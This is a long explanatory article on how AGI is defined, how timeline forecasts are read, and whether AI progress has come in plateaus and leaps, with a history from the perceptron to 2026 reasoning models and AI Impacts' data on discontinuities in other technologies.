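# When AGI might arrive, whether AI advances steadily or in leaps, and what the uncertainty means for investment

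## What do "AGI", "timeline" and "breakthrough" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. No agreed test for it exists, and forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Forecasts have shifted towards earlier dates in recent years. Expert opinion used to centre on mid-century, while the central estimates from prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power are now in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

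Some of the remaining spread in forecasts comes from how people read the history of AI. Some see steady growth and extrapolate from it. Others see long plateaus that ended only when somebody found a new method, and it is hard to tell during a plateau when it will end. The difference matters to anyone investing in AI for decades, because a payoff in 2030 is worth far more today than the same payoff in 2060. But some of the spread is only verbal, because forecasters often have different machines in mind when they say "AGI".

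### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, in a passage reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The term was meant to contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only filter spam. Its vagueness did no harm while every working system was narrow.

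Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that this has changed. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like one object from far away but like scattered points from inside. AI's abilities are uneven, so the best systems now satisfy some definitions of AGI while falling well short of others. If AI had progressed evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that AGI is already here. In September 2026, Legg called that claim premature and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

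Definitions differ most in how much work they cover. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, uses two very broad ones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats full automation as needing economic deployment too, but both AI Impacts definitions require only that the machines be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116. The wording of the questions explains part of that gap, since machines able to do every task could presumably do every job.

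OpenAI's charter has a less demanding definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google (2025) leaves out physical work and describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify which humans. Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework compares AI with skilled people, with "competent" AGI matching their 50th percentile and "expert" AGI their 90th. Yet *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes the "competent" level as that of the median human, which is a much lower bar because most people are not skilled at most jobs.

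*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to jobs. It uses a standard theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's results illustrate what "uneven" means, because it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-4 also got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both.

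Some critics reject human ability as the standard for AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that definitions restricted to cognitive tasks leave out abilities like walking. This seems right about the word "general", but the human level still has a practical meaning for forecasting. Todd argues that AI narrower than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that can do nearly everything a person can do amounts to extra workers.

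The narrowest milestones compare AI with the staff of a single company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says an AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research as a whole, so a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither has to be able to do other kinds of work, such as running a hotel or practising law. Usage figures can't show whether a company has reached these milestones. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it merges, a figure that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites as a sign that companies are close to handing over the execution of research work. But a company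 in that position might still lose more by dismissing the engineers who decide what to build and catch the mistakes than by giving up AI for software engineering.

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to replace a company's programmers in 2028, do all office work by 2036 and, once robots are good enough, do all plumbing and nursing by 2055. Asked for the date of AGI, one says 2036 and the other says 2055, because only the second forecaster's definition of AGI includes physical work.

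### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Because nobody knows the year, it is better to give a probability for each year, or the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by 2030, by 2031 and so on, than to name a single year. Survey respondents usually supply only a few of these probabilities. In AI Impacts' surveys, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst then has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

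Three different numbers can each pass for "the forecast". The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. Here is an invented forecast, simplified to six possible dates:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 25% | 35% |
| 2031 | 10% | 45% |
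| 2034 | 15% | 60% |
| 2045 | 20% | 80% |
| 2080 | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2029, the median 2034 and the mean about 2043. All three correctly summarize one person's beliefs, but they span 14 years because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, which affects the mean most. Moving the last row from 2080 to 2130 raises the mean by ten years, to 2053, without changing the mode or the median. If the last row is "never", the mean is undefined. The mode can be quite unlikely even though it is the most likely single date. Here, the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that 2029 is wrong.

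In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and later released a new forecasting model. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared its old modal year with new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030.

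The year a forecast gives can also depend on the conditions attached to it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote instead describes it as beating the top human at the vast majority of such tasks.) The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the median without the assumption falls between those years. The experts were also forecasting when most of the panel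 would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it is first built.

### How current systems work, and how people measure them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and applies layers of simple arithmetic to produce an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. During training, a program sets the parameters. It runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the answer is, works out whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

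A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, checking each prediction against what the author wrote next. They then train it further on examples of good replies and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results, such as code that passes its tests. To produce a reply, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment and adds it to the text. An AI agent is typically a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

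A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most claims about AI progress rely on one. The best-known objection comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and with enough training data a developer can give a model skill without any general ability to reason. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, since a test on which every model scores 98% can no longer rank them. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The evaluator METR instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes with a stated success rate.

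Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods, by multiplying three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware by about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Together these have let the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Methods have also improved, so reaching a given level of performance takes about a third as much compute each year as the year before. The product of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 is about 11, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They stress that every factor is uncertain and that most other published estimates are higher.

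Scaling laws connect compute to results. They are formulas that researchers fit to the errors of models of different sizes, and a simple one has the form

error = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that come from the data. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the part of the error above the floor by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11% again. Progress is therefore predictable but increasingly expensive. Genewein and colleagues call such laws highly predictive over a limited range, while noting cases where the simple forms break down. The error in question is usually the error in predicting text, however, and nobody can read off from it the year in which a model will be able to manage a laboratory.

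### Four things that can grow smoothly or jump

"AI progress" can refer to changes in inputs (compute and money), methods, the abilities that tests measure, or effects on the economy. Any of these can advance smoothly while another jumps, so anyone who calls AI progress gradual has to say which one they mean.

Inputs have grown most smoothly, at least in total. Whether methods improve steadily is more disputed. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes, but they also call the transformer a breakthrough. A single average growth rate can hide both kinds of advance.

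Whether AI abilities appear to advance steadily or in leaps depends on how they are measured. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. The study found mostly a "rising tide" of gradual improvement rather than "crashing waves", sudden leaps on narrow sets of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. METR's record moved more abruptly. The longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and on May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. These results are compatible because an average over thousands of tasks smooths out leaps on individual tasks, while the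 record for the best model changes only when another model beats it.

A technical revolution can happen without speeding up economic growth. Todd points out that electricity, computers and the internet all arrived while economic output kept growing at a steady rate of about 2% a year. The economy could also change a great deal even if AI's abilities stopped improving tomorrow. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today will need just under $1,000 of compute in ten years. Work that only a few companies can now afford to give to AI would then be cheap for everyone.

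A breakthrough is a new method that changes what people can achieve, whereas a refinement gets somewhat more out of an existing method. The distinction is a matter of judgement, and people often make it in hindsight. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity well beyond its earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that arrived all at once. A breakthrough need not cause a discontinuity, because a new method may start out worse than the mature one it will replace and overtake it too gradually to cause a jump. A company could also produce a discontinuity without any new ideas, by spending fifty times as much as anyone before it on one training run.

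## Has AI advanced in long plateaus broken by leaps?

Popular histories of AI describe booms alternating with "AI winters", periods when funders and the public lost interest. That pattern matches funding since 1980 fairly well but matches technical progress badly, because several of the methods behind today's systems matured while hardly anyone wanted to pay for anything called AI. New methods made a large difference, but the most important ones took years to make it.

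### The perceptron and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Neural networks are about as old as AI. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, which drew on earlier mathematical models of brain cells but could adjust itself to fit examples. His machine, the Mark I Perceptron, had a 400-pixel camera that sent signals through a layer of 512 weights, or adjustable parameters, to eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

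In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron with a single layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and has to switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. It switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

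Adding layers can fix this, but adding computing power can't. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967, before the book came out. But researchers lacked a good way to set the weights in the inner layers. By the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks, and the field's leaders worked on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules.

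Funders had doubts about symbolic AI as well. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a damning report by a scientific panel in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and many histories blame it for a "first AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes this in another column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. The council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the same year the US Congress barred ARPA, the military agency that reportedly paid for most of the world's AI research, from funding work without a direct military use. Congress was worried mainly about military influence over universities, rather than AI's results. The cuts hurt because a few laboratories with expensive computers relied on a few sponsors and had little to sell.

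Meanwhile, the main association for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. This is good evidence that the field kept growing, but membership doesn't measure what AI programs could do. Researchers, however, kept finding that their central problems were NP-complete or worse, so no known method could solve every large case quickly. SHRDLU, a celebrated 1971 program that answered questions about a table of toy blocks, owed its impressive dialogue to careful scripting, as its creator Terry Winograd later admitted. Interest in AI therefore grew during the 1970s while its leading methods ran into trouble, which is almost the reverse of the popular story.

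### The boom and collapse of expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, which engineers write down after interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had been building them since the late 1960s, first to work out the structure of chemical compounds and then to diagnose blood infections. The group later separated the reasoning software from the medical rules so others could load rules from their own fields. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how expert systems became an industry. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON, which started with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into working configurations, and boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computing project also brought in public money, and in 1983 the US military agency, by now renamed DARPA,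 launched a large programme of its own.

In 1984 Yale professor Drew McDermott warned a conference that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter" in which start-ups failed, sponsors left and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word "AI". By the end of the decade this was happening. DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, partly because of wider budget cuts. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

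Fashion and budgets explain some of this collapse, but the products were also disappointing. Companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. DEC, the industry's showcase, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems by 1989. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed and came to market through start-ups at about the same time. Relational databases kept their customers, and Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world. If a general loss of interest in ambitious software had caused expert systems to fail, databases should have suffered too.

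### What improved during the winter

Several AI methods made great progress during these years, often under other names. IBM had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s, though it didn't consider the original project to be AI. Its researchers gave up on encoding the rules of language and instead used a large body of text to calculate how likely each word was to follow another. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could take continuous dictation.

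Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities, published in full in 1988, gave AI a new mathematical foundation within a few years. Commercial cheque-reading machines began using neural networks in 1996. By the early 2000s, millions of robotic vacuum cleaners were cleaning people's homes.

So the winter that began in the late 1980s was mainly a pause in funding and confidence. Rule-based systems also failed technically, since they never delivered the general abilities their supporters had promised. The lack of funding may have slowed other approaches by reducing opportunities for graduate students and young researchers. But Haigh also suggests that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. Nobody can say which effect was larger.

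### Backpropagation and its 26-year wait

The missing method for training inner layers became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation in *Nature*. Backpropagation starts with the error at the network's output and works backwards one layer at a time, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error. Developers still train neural networks this way.

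Its first high-profile success was reading handwritten digits, which took Bell Labs about ten years to turn into a product. Digits were a manageable problem because there are only ten of them and the US Postal Service could supply examples. Harder problems needed far more data and computing power, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, though small groups kept improving them. Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks, which scan an image with the same small filters everywhere, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it in the others. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech-transcription system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

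The 2012 ImageNet competition changed most people's minds about neural networks. Each program labeled photographs using 1,000 categories. It made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, got 15.3%, while the runner-up got 26.2%. Neural networks won again with about 12% in 2013 and 7% in 2014.

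On this measure, 2012 was clearly a leap. But very little about AlexNet was new in principle. Backpropagation was 26 years old, and specialists already knew about convolutional networks. By 2012, though, researchers had over a million labelled photographs, as well as graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that turned out to be a cheap way to do many calculations at once. AlexNet combined all of these with several new refinements.

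### From the transformer to reasoning models

The transformer of 2017 had a shorter history. Its central component, attention, came out of earlier work on machine translation and lets a network calculate which other words in a passage matter most for interpreting each word. Previous language networks had mostly processed text one word at a time. The transformer could process all the words of a passage at once during training, which suits GPUs very well.

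OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was a transformer with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added a free chat window and further training based on people's ratings of its answers. It was a much bigger event for the public than for specialists, because developers had been able to apply for access to GPT-3 since 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT on scaling up.

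Resources created for other purposes also contributed a lot to the speed of what followed. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making nearly 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games, and could quickly switch more production to GPUs. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work was done on computers. The world's supply of computing power for AI has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year.

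In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and developers train it by rewarding chains that end in a correct result. People had known for a couple of years that language models did better when asked to work step by step, but training them to do so at scale was new. It gave developers a second way to use computing power, because a model could now improve its answer by reasoning for longer.

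The effects came quickly. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points, though such models still had difficulty telling the time, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Coding agents built on reasoning models improved just as fast. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the best systems fixed about 4% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench tests in late 2023 and 96% in the current version by October 2026. Much of the rise came late. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports an increase from 60% to nearly 100% in a single year. These scores overstate how useful the agents were. METR asked the software's maintainers to review fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected about half.

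AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel credits scaling, the use of ever more compute and data, with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, and thinks that constraints on both are now shifting progress towards reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. That phase would still rely partly on scaling, because a model that reasons for longer uses more compute. The panel doesn't predict a plateau. It calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects equally large surprises in the next five if that pace continues.

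Putting the three most influential methods side by side gives the following delays:

| Method | Year | Result along the way | Wide effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Cheque reading, 1996 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Training to reason | 2024 | Olympiad gold, 2025 | Hundreds of mathematical results, 2026 | 2 years |

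The table can't establish that the delay is shrinking. A method from 2020 that will take 26 years to have a wide effect can't be in the table yet, so the recent entries are bound to have short delays. The end dates are also debatable. Counting from backpropagation to cheque reading gives 10 years, and measuring the transformer's effect by its use among researchers would give much less than five. Astral Codex Ten does give a good reason why the delay might be shrinking, arguing that companies now have enormous amounts of compute ready for any new method they are willing to bet on.

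### The mathematical results of 2026

The strongest case for a leap in AI is mathematics in 2026. Five years earlier, all AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Towards the end of 2025, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry (The Decoder, *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*). In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly famous problem resolved by a language model. OpenAI then resolved ten major open problems in August and Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September.

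On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which works out to about 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% settled special cases. When they counted, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

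The most striking result in the release was on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeros of a particular function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip from 0 to 1, and the hypothesis puts them all on the centre line, at ½. Before October, nobody had excluded them from more than a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model proved that none lie beyond ⅞ and so, by symmetry, that none lie below ⅛. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups confirmed the proof a day later.

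This surprised nearly everyone. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Yet a count of solved open problems makes progress look more sudden than it is. An open problem is one that mathematicians haven't solved, so an AI could advance from primary-school sums to Olympiad problems to doctoral work without adding to the count. The count would then rise quickly as the AI passed the best human mathematicians in one area after another. The record for 2021 to 2026 looks like a very steep climb of this kind, but it is impossible to tell whether the climb was smooth, because no common scale covers both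 word problems and the Riemann hypothesis.

Some of the burst also came from people giving models these problems for the first time. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, users found that two older models could prove one of them, the existence of non-sofic groups, in an ordinary chat window. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls this an overhang of proofs. Part of the ability had existed, unused, before the announcement. Cost was not an obstacle for most problems. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Navier–Stokes, however, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars.

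Mathematicians disagree more about how inventive these proofs are than about how important they are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that the October result on the zeros combined ideas people had already toyed with, but that the November proof seemed, at first glance, completely different. The November proof is too long for anyone to make a firmer judgment yet. Mathematicians are also still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If the draft is correct, the Riemann hypothesis was within reach of an unaided human in the same year.

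### New methods or more compute?

People who think that rare inventions opened each era can point to cases where more resources didn't make up for a missing invention. No amount of compute lets a single-layer perceptron recognise when exactly one of two inputs is on. DARPA's 1983 programme assumed that the existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Hardware improved enormously, but hand-written rules still didn't produce general abilities. Cyc, a project to write down common sense as rules, received more than $500 million and grew to 30 million rules without achieving its aim of learning the rest by reading.

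The rival explanation is that growing compute made old ideas work. Its strongest evidence is the period from 1986 to 2012, when researchers had backpropagation but could use it only on narrow problems such as reading digits. IBM's speech recognition improved through more text and faster computers, and GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of an existing design. On this view, new ideas also depend on hardware, because researchers find what works by experimenting, and cheaper chips let them run more experiments. AlexNet, for example, appeared soon after GPUs made it affordable to train.

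These two cases are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. Expert systems eventually had plenty of compute but the wrong method, while neural networks had a workable method for decades but too little compute, so neither got far. This suggests that progress needed both compute and the right method, and that there is no general answer to which one drove it. In Astral Codex Ten's version of this view, each new method allows scaling to continue once the old one stops turning compute into results efficiently.

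The readings differ about what happens in a plateau. The trend in computing costs gives a rough idea of when a plateau will end if researchers have the right method and are waiting for hardware, but not if they lack a method. The two situations look alike to people at the time. In 1995 a sceptic could reasonably have said that neural networks needed a new idea, when what they needed most was about 17 years of cheaper chips and more data. A supporter of expert systems could also have said that they only needed cheaper chips and more data, and would have been wrong.

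### Why a list of famous events always looks uneven

Any history told through landmarks will seem to consist of plateaus and leaps, because the writer leaves out the years between them. Suppose an ability doubles every year. It becomes useful to businesses at 10 times its starting level, beats human experts at 1,000 times and solves a famous problem at a million times. These events fall after about 3, 10 and 20 years. A historian would record three breakthroughs with gaps of seven and ten years between them, even though the ability grew at a constant rate.

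The choice of landmarks also depends on when the list is made. Astral Codex Ten lists discoveries "on the road to modern LLMs", so it goes from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 straight to modern deep learning in 2010, leaving out backpropagation, Pearl's probabilistic methods and the speech recognition that reached ordinary computers. A list made in 1985 would have featured expert systems and probably left out neural networks. With so few events, adding or dropping one changes the average gap between them by years.

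One can just as easily mistake a leap for steady growth. A smooth curve fitted to the winning ImageNet scores would hide that in 2012 the winner beat the runner-up by nearly 11 percentage points. Telling the two patterns apart requires regular measurements of the same quantity, starting well before the event, and for most of AI's history nobody took them.

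## How often does a technology jump far ahead of its trend?

Other technologies have much longer records than AI. Historians know the heights of ancient buildings, the speeds of nineteenth-century ships and the strength of most explosives, so we can check how often an invention jumped far ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, begun in 2015 and extended until 2020, collects many such checks. Clear jumps of a century or more ahead of the trend were rare, with about one per thousand years in the average trend.

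### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate the size of a jump. The researchers choose a metric with historical data, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. For each new record, they judge the trend up to that point, usually a straight line or growth by a constant percentage. They subtract the value expected from the trend on that date from the new record, then divide the difference by the old yearly rate to get the size of the jump in years. They call a jump of ten to a hundred years a moderate discontinuity and a jump of a hundred years or more a large one.

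Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. The trend predicted 610, so the extra 190 units are a jump of 95 years at the earlier rate.

For exponential growth, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences:

jump in years = log(new record ÷ predicted record) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a record doubled every ten years, rising from 25 to 100 over two decades, and five years later someone reaches 1,600. If the trend had continued, the record would have been about 141. The new record is about 11.3 times that, or three and a half doublings, so the jump equals 35 years of progress at the old rate. Fitting a straight line to the same history instead gives an old rate of 3.75 units a year and a jump of 395 years.

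The size of a jump therefore depends a lot on which curve the researcher picks. When the shape is unclear, AI Impacts leans towards exponential growth, which usually makes jumps smaller. Even an exponential curve can exaggerate a jump. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships used to calculate that trend had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the jump is only 11 or 13 years.

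The method also misses leaps that follow a plateau, because it only detects progress that gets ahead of the old trend. If a record normally rises by 2 units a year, gets stuck for thirty years and then rises by 60 units in a day, the method measures a jump of zero, since the trend predicted the same total. Many people see this pattern in the history of AI.

### What the search found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends (38 by the count on the project's main page). It reports ten events that were each worth over a century of earlier progress and five worth between ten and a hundred years. The researchers judged all 15 to be "robust", meaning that they clearly departed from a well-established trend. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best guess from earlier data, but those data were so patchy that this wasn't very surprising.

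These are the ten largest cases:

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
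| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

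Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Jumps often coincided with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7. If this pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, such as the tallest Egyptian pyramid, which nobody surpassed in height for nearly four thousand years.

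A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Penicillin didn't make American deaths from syphilis fall suddenly below their trend, partly because doctors already had an effective treatment, though it was terrible to take. After the printing press was invented, the number of books produced began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, but researchers couldn't confidently identify a jump.

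AlexNet's win in 2012 didn't reach the ten-year threshold either. It cut the winning ImageNet error rate by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 the year before. At the previous year's rate, that is 4.4 years of progress in one year, or a jump of 3.4 years. However, one earlier year of progress is too little to establish a trend.

### The atomic bomb and the first flight across the Atlantic

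The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of it. Over about a thousand years, people raised this from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. (A straight line through these rough figures would make the jump about three million years, so the 7,000 in the table is the cautious estimate.)

Grace suggests several causes for the jump in explosive power. Nuclear weapons use a source of energy far more concentrated than the chemical energy in ordinary explosives. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, so by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The US government then spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on it. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so half the material doesn't give half the explosion.

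However, the rough estimates that exist don't show that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives. So although the bomb was thousands of years ahead of its trend on one measure, it may not have been ahead at all in cost-effectiveness.

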